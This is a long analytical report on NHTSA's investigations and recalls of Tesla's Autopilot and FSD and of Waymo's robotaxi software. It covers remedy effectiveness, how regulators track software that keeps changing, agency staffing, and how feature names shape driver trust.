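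Tesla defined the defect in cautious terms. In certain circumstances, it wrote, the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It gave no cause. The remedy would vary with each car's hardware, but Tesla listed four main changes:

- more prominent visual alerts
- simpler ways to turn Autosteer on and off
- extra checks when the driver turned it on, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic controls such as stop signs
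- suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising it

A larger on-screen message can help a driver who glances at the screen, but it helps less if the driver is looking at a phone. Simpler controls make more sense as a response to the accidental cancellations, because they could reduce confusion about which features are on. Suspension gives drivers a reason to change their habits. But Tesla can suspend only the drivers whose inattention its cars detect, and the drivers in the crashes NHTSA investigated had passed the existing checks. The benefit of suspension therefore depends on how much the checks improved.

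Since 2017, the NTSB had wanted Tesla to limit the roads on which drivers could use Autosteer, but the remedy did not include that limit. In its report, Tesla describes Autosteer without FSD's city-street steering as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways". Under the remedy, drivers could still use it elsewhere, with extra checks. Tesla could have used maps to block that use. General Motors' Super Cruise, a competing Level 2 system, works only on roads the company has mapped.

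The recall also covered cars as old as the 2012 model year, and a software update could not add a driver-facing camera to those that lacked one. Tesla listed no change for slippery roads, although loss of grip accounted for 145 of the crashes. More alerts would probably have prevented few of these, because the cars usually left their lanes almost immediately after losing grip.

Tesla promised to "further encourage" drivers to meet their responsibilities but, as in the FSD Beta recall, set no measurable target. It did not specify how much more often drivers would have to look at the road or how quickly they would have to respond to a warning.

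### Nearly every car got the update

Tesla began sending out the remedy in December 2023, starting with software version 2023.44.30. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 1,821,966 cars, about 90 percent of the total, had received it by the first report in May 2024. By January 2026, 2,007,492 had, or 98.8 percent. Some of the remaining 23,728 are probably no longer on the road, although Tesla reported that none of the two million cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe, since some of them are more than ten years old.

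NHTSA began to doubt the remedy long before Tesla finished distributing it, although the recall was a success by the usual measure. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, the agency opened a recall query, RQ24009. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists four reasons for the query: crashes after the remedy, the agency's own preliminary tests of updated cars, an optional part of the remedy, and related updates that Tesla had sent outside the recall.

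NHTSA listed 20 crashes, mostly reported under the crash-reporting order, and no injuries. The crashes fell into the three main categories from its earlier analysis: frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental cancellation. They show that the remedy had not eliminated such crashes, but not whether it had made them less common. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same categories in the roughly thirteen months to the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month between the recall and the opening of the query.

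That comparison is unreliable, though it appears to favour Tesla. NHTSA did not describe the 20 crashes as a complete count, Tesla was still updating cars during those months, and some crash reports arrive late. The agency also published no figures for how far people had driven with Autopilot on. The 20 crashes therefore do not establish either that the recall failed or that it cut crashes by three quarters.

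A clearer problem is that part of the remedy is optional. Tesla told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to this part and that drivers could easily reverse it, but the agency did not identify which part it was. Owners who dislike being interrupted are unlikely to choose a stricter setting, though they may need it most. The quarterly reports count cars as remedied whether or not this part of the fix is turned on, so the 98.8 percent figure may include many cars in which it is off.

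Tesla had also released other updates that appeared to address the problems NHTSA had investigated. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the recall. If the cars needed these updates to be safe, Tesla should have declared them as part of the remedy. The updates also make the recall harder to evaluate, since any fall in crashes could be due to the official remedy, the other updates or both.

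The query was still open in 2025, by which time Tesla had released many more versions of its software.

### Testing the updated cars

NHTSA gave no results from its preliminary tests when it opened the query. Journalists and consumer groups had already tried the update. Consumer Reports found that its testers could still use Autosteer with the cabin camera covered, and on roads other than controlled-access highways. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested an updated Model Y, and it drove through two stop signs without slowing down.

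Fowler's test shows that a driver could still use Autosteer on city streets with junctions it could not handle. It does not show that the update made the car drive worse, because Tesla never designed basic Autosteer to stop at stop signs. The result with the covered camera is more worrying, because the car would keep steering after losing its best view of the driver. These tests are good evidence of what the updated software allowed, but they involved too few cars and drivers to show whether ordinary owners became more attentive.

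Even drivers who respond to alerts may not watch the road much more. In a small study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers using Autopilot learned to respond just enough to stop its warnings from escalating. The study did not test the recall remedy, but it shows why counting answered warnings would be a poor way to measure attention, since a driver can tug the wheel at every warning and look at a phone in between.

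### What happened to driver monitoring afterwards

Tesla later loosened some of its checks on drivers in FSD. In 2024, version 12.4 began to rely mainly on the cabin camera, and drivers who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to tug the wheel regularly. This was arguably an improvement, because where a driver looks is better evidence of attention than a slight force on the wheel. However, a driver with no hands on the wheel may take longer to intervene.

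In December 2025 a user asked Musk whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed drivers to text, and he answered that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. This step is much harder to defend than the previous one, because texting while driving is illegal in nearly every state and a driver reading a message cannot see a hazard that the software has missed. The crashes in EA22-002 happened because the car failed to recognise a danger and the driver was not looking. The risk may be small if the software can reliably judge when traffic is safe enough for texting.

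These changes show how easily a company can alter driver monitoring in an ordinary release. They do not prove that Tesla reversed the recall, because they were made to FSD and the 2023 remedy was written for Autosteer. In the rolling-stop recall, Tesla promised to keep the function disabled in all later versions, but its report for 23V-838 contains no similar promise about alerts, checks or suspensions.

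### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's robotaxis offer a simpler test of whether a software recall works, because they have no driver who might ignore an alert. Waymo also owns the cars, so it can update all of them without waiting for customers.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus misjudged themselves to be in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

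Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, gives the dates. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to conduct a recall. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

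Waymo gave a much better explanation than Tesla did in 2023, identifying the release that introduced the fault, the two functions that interacted badly, and the exact behaviour it had changed. It also updated every car within twelve days. Yet its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo refused because it believed the recent fixes were enough. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026.

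On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the recall remedy was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

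Waymo's fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo corrected it, and about 35 school weeks passed between the correction and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, two thirds would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have roughly halved, even before allowing for the growth of Waymo's fleet. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA's filing withholds the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

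Halving the rate would still be a poor result for a car that is supposed to stop every time. Waymo may have corrected the fault it described while other faults produced the same behaviour, which is just as dangerous to a child crossing the road whatever the cause. A precise description of a software fault helps engineers repair it, but NHTSA also has to check whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped.

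### Keeping cars off the freeway until a fix exists

Waymo has handled its freeway problems differently, by restricting where its cars can drive while it works on the software. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes six occasions in April 2026 when cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo imposed restrictions again.

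Waymo filed a recall in June, while the remedy was still in development (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

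The problem returned that autumn, with eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

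On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the permanent remedy was still in development. Waymo had also used an interim remedy for flooded roads that spring, which NHTSA recorded as tighter weather limits and new maps.

This kind of restriction is easy to check. A robotaxi that stays off the freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. Deciding when to lift the restriction is difficult. Waymo did so twice in 2026, and similar incidents followed both times. Federal law did not require Waymo to prove to NHTSA that the June software worked before it sent cars back.

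Tesla could have limited Autosteer to controlled-access highways in the same way while it tested better driver monitoring. That would have cost Tesla more, because its customers had paid for their cars and many used Autosteer on other roads. Some of those drivers might also have been safer with Autosteer. But the restriction would have prevented Autosteer crashes at rural junctions like the one in Warrenton, whether or not the driver noticed an alert.

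### What a test of the remedy would need

For Autopilot, the most direct measure would be how long drivers look away from the road and how quickly they react when something appears ahead. Tesla's own attention checks are not enough to measure this, because drivers who passed them still crashed. NHTSA could ask researchers to fit a sample of cars with independent eye-tracking cameras and record the same drivers before and after the update. Tesla could also have sent the remedy first to a randomly chosen half of the fleet. The other half would have waited a few more weeks, which is a serious drawback, but the full rollout took months anyway.

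Crash data could also show whether the remedy worked, but more slowly. A remedy is supposed to stay in place for years, so investigators have much longer to collect data than they do for a version that Tesla replaces in ten days. At the earlier pace of 17 crashes a month in the three main categories, NHTSA would need about three months of data before the remedy and three months after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the rate. Detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 20 months of data on each side. Both estimates assume that all cars update at once and that Autopilot use stays constant. In practice, NHTSA would need monthly mileage, a record of which cars had the optional setting on, and the dates of every other update that affected driver monitoring.

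Waymo's remedy is easier to test because the car either stays stopped for a school bus or does not. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violations would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars met one such bus a week, the fleet would reach that total in a week. Waymo would have to count every encounter, including those that no police officer or bus camera recorded.

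The company would also have to repeat the test after later updates. The school-bus fault appeared when engineers changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, even though the software still had the feature that made cars give way to buses.

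## How does an agency investigate software that changes during the investigation?

Defect investigations work best on parts that stay the same while engineers study them, such as a cracked brake hose that can sit in a laboratory for a year. Tesla may replace the version of FSD involved in a crash on most cars within weeks, and its updates can improve or worsen the behaviour under investigation at any time. NHTSA has faced this problem in two investigations of FSD, one into poor visibility and one into traffic violations.

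In both cases NHTSA defined the subject as "all versions" of FSD, whatever Tesla called them. If the agency had named a single version, the next update would have left it investigating software that hardly anyone used. But it now has to group crashes that involved quite different programs. One crash in the visibility case happened in November 2023, before Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network.

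### A fix begun the day after a crash report

That crash, on 28 November, killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day Tesla began developing an update to its "degradation detection system", the software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. The timing suggests that the report prompted the fix, or that the same internal review led to both.

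NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, that October, after linking the death to three other crashes. By March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the case covered nine crashes, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. The number of cars under investigation had grown from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. NHTSA had extended the last model year covered from 2024 to 2026, so Tesla presumably built many of the extra cars while the case was open.

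By then, Tesla had analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had received it. But more than twenty months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had received it.

Three out of nine crashes is a weak result for a fix, and the figure is uncertain. Tesla could feed recordings from a crash into the new software to see whether and how early it would have raised an alert. That would not show whether the driver would have reacted in time, which might be why Tesla wrote "may". The figure also comes from Tesla alone, and nine crashes are too few to predict what share of future crashes the update would prevent.

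NHTSA was concerned that the software failed to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly "both as originally deployed and later updated". In the crashes it reviewed, the system warned drivers only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla's answers had also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The agency's theory of the defect changed during the investigation too. In October 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency described it as a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. The second version is easier to investigate, because engineers can compare when the view deteriorated with when the alert came. It could also lead to a narrower remedy, because Tesla might fix that defect with earlier warnings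 even if FSD drove no better in fog.

### Crashes that Tesla could not find

The count of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

To find the relevant crashes, Tesla has to search its records for those that happened while FSD was on and something obscured the view. The search will miss crashes if the records for some months do not mark FSD as engaged, or if nobody has labelled the glare in the video. This problem is different from the late reports that led to NHTSA's audit, because a company can report every crash on time and still be unable to sort them by cause.

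Missing labels can also distort a comparison between software versions. Suppose ten glare crashes happen in the six months before an update and ten in the six months after it. If Tesla labelled only half of the early crashes but all of the later ones, its records will show five before and ten after, and the update will seem to have doubled the number of crashes. If labelling got worse instead, an update that had no effect could appear to reduce crashes. NHTSA would need to know when the labelling changed before relying on Tesla's figures for the effect of a fix.

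In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company's engineers use often, and whether that definition has changed. In software, a regression usually means that something that worked in an earlier version fails in a later one. The agency also asked for any comparisons of performance between versions. If Tesla tracks regressions in detecting fog or glare, it may already have much of the evidence that investigators need.

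NHTSA also wanted details of every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including the tradeoffs Tesla made. Unnecessary braking annoys drivers and can cause rear-end crashes, but software that brakes less readily for false hazards may also miss more real ones. Updates that Tesla released as improvements could therefore have contributed to the problem NHTSA was investigating.

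The relevant change may be much older. Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" in an earlier answer, and the agency then requested the emails, test records and data behind it. NHTSA thinks the document is relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guessed from the title that the document would show radar catching hazards that cameras miss. Musk has argued that ordinary radar makes the combined system less safe by adding noise. If the document does contain tests in which radar caught such hazards, it could help NHTSA establish when Tesla knew, or should have known, of a defect.

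### When a supervising driver has no time to act

NHTSA opened the second investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns FSD running red lights, entering lanes of oncoming traffic, and going the wrong way from marked turning lanes. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver is expected to supervise it and intervene when necessary. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA accepts that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, but it is investigating whether some of the system's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" because they are unexpected. The Autopilot investigation of 2021 to 2024 was mostly about drivers who had stopped watching, whereas in this one a driver might be watching and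 still intervene too late.

Suppose a car on FSD and an oncoming car are each travelling at 45 miles per hour, 260 feet apart, when FSD swerves across the centre line. They will meet in about two seconds. A driver who needs a second and a half to notice the swerve and begin to correct it has half a second left. Better driver monitoring would do little to prevent that crash.

The theory is less convincing for some red lights. Although an attentive driver can see the light from far away and brake at any time, drivers expect the car to brake and cannot tell at first whether FSD has missed the light or will brake late. NHTSA found that in at least some of the crashes the car seemed to have stopped properly and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. By then the driver had good reason to think that FSD had recognised the light. Some owners also complained that the screen showed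 the wrong colour or that the car gave no sign of what it was about to do.

By 3 December, NHTSA had 80 reports, up from 58. These were 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash-reporting order and four media reports. The increase does not show that FSD was getting worse, because news of an investigation encourages owners to complain, and complaints accounted for 18 of the 22 new reports. Reports under the crash-reporting order, which depend less on publicity, rose only from 11 to 14.

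### The December 2025 information request

On the same day, the agency sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which is a good model of how to investigate software that keeps changing. These are the most useful requests for that purpose:

| What NHTSA asked for | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| The FSD version and map version in each incident | See whether incidents cluster in one release, or come from a bad map |
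| Miles per month with FSD engaged, not engaged, suspended or unknown | Turn monthly counts into rates |
| Each relevant change, with its date, reason and expected or actual effect | Check whether incidents fell after Tesla said they would |
| Which cars could get each change, by hardware, and when | Find cars that still lack a fix |
| Relevant changes that might go out within the next 120 days | Prepare to test a fix, or question it, before its release |
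| Whether Tesla would file a recall for each change and, if not, why | Make Tesla defend its decision to treat a safety repair as an ordinary update |

The map version would help with cases like the junction in Joppa, where NHTSA has not explained what Tesla changed. If the FSD version stayed the same but the map changed and the violations stopped, the map was probably at fault. The "expected effect" is useful only if Tesla recorded it before the release, when its engineers did not yet know the result. The agency can then check a prediction, such as that an update will halve red-light violations, against what happened.

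Besides software records, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the car detected, its planned actions, what it displayed to the driver, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This evidence is needed to test the theory about sudden manoeuvres. NHTSA also asked how many miles each car had driven on FSD before the incident, and whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed or had a free trial. If most incidents involved people in their first week with the system, inexperience might be part of the explanation.

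The biggest omission from NHTSA's data requests is mileage by software version. Tesla had to give the version for each incident, but only the total miles for each month. Suppose an old version has 12 red-light violations and a new one has 8 in the same month. If the old version covered 60 percent of the miles, the two have the same violation rate. If it covered 80 percent, the new version's rate is about 2.7 times as high. NHTSA could estimate the split from release dates, but Tesla could provide it directly. In July 2026 the agency again asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by version.

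In its two letters, NHTSA did not specifically request a working copy of the software involved in each crash or a test car running it. Without either, it cannot repeat a failure on the version that caused it and then test the same situation on the next version. Tesla can reinstall old software, as it did after the false-braking update in 2021, so NHTSA could reasonably ask for this.

NHTSA had made most of the useful requests before. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first letter in the visibility case, the agency asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash and a log of relevant changes, with the expected and actual reductions in the crash rate. It also asked when each update became available and what Tesla planned for the next 120 days. Sixteen months later, the agency still did not know when the fix begun in June 2024 had reached cars, or which cars had received it.

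One possible reason is that Tesla had not finished the fix when it answered. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) moved the deadline for the change log to 31 January 2025. A 120-day forecast made that day would have ended on 31 May, so it would not have covered an update released in June. The agency needed Tesla to keep the log current. A period of 120 days is much shorter than an investigation and, at the pace of releases in autumn 2026, covers only about twelve versions.

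### Answers that arrive several versions late

Tesla's answers to the December 2025 letter were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, extended the deadline to 23 February for nearly every question. Tesla had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and still had 8,313 results to read at about 300 a day. It then expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions, so 80 separate incidents would take eight weeks.

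Tesla also complained that it was answering three large requests from NHTSA at once, over a period that included Christmas. The complaint is fair, because the agency wanted logs, video and a detailed timeline for each crash. But the keyword search suggests that Tesla did not routinely tag reports of FSD breaking traffic law, even though such reports are basic safety information for a system that drives on city streets.

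NHTSA then granted more extensions. It gave Tesla until 9 March to send vehicle logs and video, and later agreed to a schedule for crash data and narratives that ended on 17 April, 135 days after the original letter. The history of software changes was due on 13 April. It is surprising that Tesla needed so long to "locate, review, compile and format" this history, because a company that updates driving software this often should already have a list of what it changed and why.

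In the March memo that set this date, NHTSA also recorded an agreement to limit the history and the related tests to FSD (Supervised). The limit makes the request more manageable, but the answer would leave out the FSD Beta software that Tesla recalled in 2023, partly for the turn-lane errors that NHTSA is now investigating again. The older records could help the agency find out whether the 2023 remedy ever worked.

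The same thing happened in the visibility case. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 but did not send its new questions until July. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then gave Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those for the crash data and the history of changes. The timeline shows how much the software changed in the meantime.

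| Date | Investigations | FSD software |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in poor visibility | City driving still uses many hand-written rules |
| 27–28 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash, then starts a fix | City driving has used an end-to-end network since early 2024 |
| 17 October 2024 | PE24031 opens | Version 13.2.1 follows in December |
| 31 January 2025 | Extended deadline for the first visibility answers | In April, Tesla announces a new way of handling glare |
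| 7 October 2025 | PE25012 opens | Tesla updates FSD the same week |
| 3 December 2025 | NHTSA sends its questions on traffic violations | Version 14.2.1 is in use that month |
| 18 March 2026 | PE24031 becomes EA26002 | Version 14.3 is on the road by 9 April |
| 17 April 2026 | Last extended deadline on traffic violations | Version 14.3 series |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline on visibility | Version 14.3.7 is current in late August, and 14.3.13 by late October |
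| Early December 2026 | No announced outcome in either case | Version 15 is reaching its first customers |

NHTSA learned of some changes from Tesla's public statements. In an April 2025 call with investors, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency cited that call in March 2026, and in July it asked which cars and versions had the capability and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also quoted the version 13.2.1 release notes on handling obstructed cameras. Investigators should read such statements, but a company's promotional claims to investors are a poor substitute for an up-to-date change log.

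By early December 2026, the visibility case was almost 26 months old and the traffic case was 14 months old. NHTSA does not appear to have closed either one, upgraded the traffic case or asked for a recall. If it finds a defect and Tesla refuses to recall the cars, the agency would convene a panel to decide whether to force a recall, according to *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (Marquette, 2026). That panel would have to consider evidence about software that most owners had stopped using long before.

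Outsiders know even less than NHTSA about what changed. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep slides about planned FSD changes secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own systems. That is a good reason to protect a plan before release, but it weakens once the update has been out for years. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire answer, so no public version exists. Almost everything the public knows about the June 2024 fix comes from a few sentences in NHTSA's summaries.

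### Does NHTSA have the staff?

NHTSA lost staff while these cases were open. It had about 800 employees before the cuts of early 2025, after growing by 30 percent under President Biden, according to Just Auto. *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff* (Laing, 2025) reported the first round that February; 4 percent would be about 32 people. NHTSA called the cuts "modest". Senator Maria Cantwell later said the agency had lost 25 percent of its employees and that its Office of Automation had at one point been down to four people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

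Musk was then leading the government's cost-cutting effort, and NHTSA was investigating his company. Fortune (2025) reported that he had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls. His position was a serious conflict of interest, though it does not prove that the cuts were aimed at the Tesla cases. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical employees and would rehire in some areas if necessary, according to Allwork.Space.

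The cuts cannot explain all of the delay. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 26 of the 27 NHTSA investigations it examined from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own time targets. NHTSA was already slow before it expanded and when Tesla's software changed less often.

NHTSA has kept some of its expertise. Its Office of Defects Investigation has an Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, which is running the audit of Tesla's late crash reports. The July 2026 letter also shows that someone at the agency understands how machine-learning systems can fail. In it, NHTSA asked about training data and cut-off scores, and requested counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed hazards for Tesla's visibility software. Checking the answers takes more people than asking good questions, however. Tesla's reply could include years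 of test records for dozens of versions, and NHTSA would need engineers with enough time to find what is missing or wrong.

### Should a fix wait for a ruling?

The best argument for Tesla's approach is that updates can protect drivers long before NHTSA reaches a decision. Tesla started its visibility fix 111 days before the agency opened a case, and the agency still has not reached a finding. Even a fix that helped in a third of crashes in poor visibility could save lives over two years. Punishing companies for changing software during an investigation would also give them a reason to leave dangerous software in place.

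This is a good reason to let Tesla release fixes quickly, but not to let it release them without disclosing them. The law doesn't require a manufacturer to hold back a repair until NHTSA rules or the manufacturer files a recall. The 2021 recall for false braking didn't delay the repair, because Tesla had begun sending it out before filing its report.

Fast updates also help only if they are improvements. In 2024, the year Tesla began working on better detection of poor visibility, it removed the chime from one of its visibility alerts. Tesla may have had evidence that drivers responded better to the new alert, and NHTSA has asked for that evidence. But the change reached drivers as quickly as a fix would have, and no regulator had checked whether it made them safer.

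Tesla could have told NHTSA and its customers which software version contained the June 2024 fix as soon as the fix was ready. An owner driving into low sun could then have checked the version number on the car's screen to see whether the car had the fix.

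## Do the names and advertising affect safety, and who can police them?

When a car on Autopilot or FSD crashes, Tesla usually points out that the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Critics reply that the company's advertising and names such as "Full Self-Driving" lead drivers to trust the system too much and pay less attention, so they aren't ready to step in when the software makes a mistake.

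Inattention clearly leads to crashes. In many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed before the 2023 recall, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds and the driver barely reacted. There is also good evidence that names change what people believe, but it is much less certain that a different name would have made those drivers pay attention.

### What people infer from a name

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the makers. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", and 33 percent or less thought so for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the others.

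The respondents had little except the names to go on, which makes the survey a fairly direct test of the names. But Autopilot was the most famous of the five, so some people were probably answering from what they had heard about Tesla. The company objected that the survey did not represent its owners. The complaint is reasonable, because someone who has used Autopilot for a month knows much more about it than its name.

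A 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, used invented names to avoid the influence of famous ones. It introduced 90 people to the same driver-assistance system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for the rest. The AutonoDrive briefing emphasised what the system could do, while the DriveAssist briefing emphasised its limits. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent in the DriveAssist group. Because both the name and the briefing differed, the experiment tested their combined effect. Buyers also encounter a system's name and sales pitch together.

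Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany on whether Autopilot confused drivers, and 47 of 675 respondents (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 5 and 9 percent. Most respondents did not make this mistake, but if American owners were like the Germans surveyed, 7 percent of the two million cars in the 2023 recall would mean about 140,000 drivers with a dangerous misconception.

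A survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, published by the Insurance Institute in 2022, complicates the argument about names. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 percent were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as were 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPilot Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", yet more of its users were complacent. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and General Motors has shown them doing so in its advertising. Owners may learn more about a system from what it lets them do than from its name.

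### From belief to behaviour

People who overestimate a system in a survey may still watch the road when they use it. The best evidence on attention comes from studies that film drivers. In one, published in 2021, the Insurance Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Those who used Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The system's name cannot explain the change because it stayed the same, but presumably the drivers had got used to a system that usually worked.

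A name therefore probably matters most in the first weeks, before drivers have much experience with the system. Those weeks matter for FSD because so many of its users are new. But no published study appears to have shown that renaming a system reduces crashes, or even that it makes drivers look at the road more.

Tesla has changed the names of its driver-assistance systems several times, but never in a way that isolates the effect of the name. When it added "(Supervised)" to FSD in 2024, it was also moving city driving to an end-to-end network and relaxing the rule about hands on the wheel. Any change in drivers' attention that year could have come from the name, the software or the monitoring. Comparing Europe with the United States doesn't isolate the effect either, because both the name and the product differ. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of FSD than the American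 one, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

Tesla could run a proper test cheaply. It gives new buyers a 30-day trial of FSD, and its cars have cameras that check where the driver is looking. It could display "Self-Driving" on the screen for a randomly chosen half and "Assisted Driving" for the rest, then compare the share of each group locked out of FSD for inattention. If 10 percent of the "Self-Driving" group were locked out during the trial, Tesla would need about 3,200 drivers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lower rate of 8 percent in the "Assisted Driving" group. Lockouts don't catch all inattention, but this limitation would apply to both groups.

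### What NHTSA can do about a name

No federal agency approves the names of driver-assistance features. NHTSA can act on defects, and it can use a name as part of its evidence that a manufacturer should have foreseen misuse. It used "Autopilot" this way when explaining the findings that led to the 2023 recall. The agency wrote that the word "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may lead drivers to trust the automation too much. It added that other carmakers generally choose more conservative words, such as "assist". In the Florida case, the judge summarised this as a finding that the name is "itself misleading", which is stronger than the agency's "may".

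The recall did not change the name. NHTSA can press a manufacturer to repair a vehicle, but a slogan on a website is not part of the vehicle. The label on the car's screen is a harder case, because it is part of the software and an update can replace it. NHTSA could argue that a misleading label contributes to a defect, as a badly designed warning light can. It does not appear to have made this argument against Tesla.

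However, NHTSA has warned Tesla that its social media posts may mislead drivers into thinking that its cars can work as robotaxis, according to the legal blog Cases of Note (2025). The agency emailed the warning in May 2024 and published it that November. It had found several posts that seemed to conflict with Tesla's instructions to drivers, including one Tesla had shared about a man who used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. NHTSA asked Tesla to revisit its communications. Tesla replied that its manual and other materials already told drivers that the cars were not autonomous.

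NHTSA could only ask Tesla to change its public messaging. In December 2025, Musk told a user that FSD would allow texting in some traffic, which contradicted Tesla's own instructions far more directly than the posts NHTSA had complained about.

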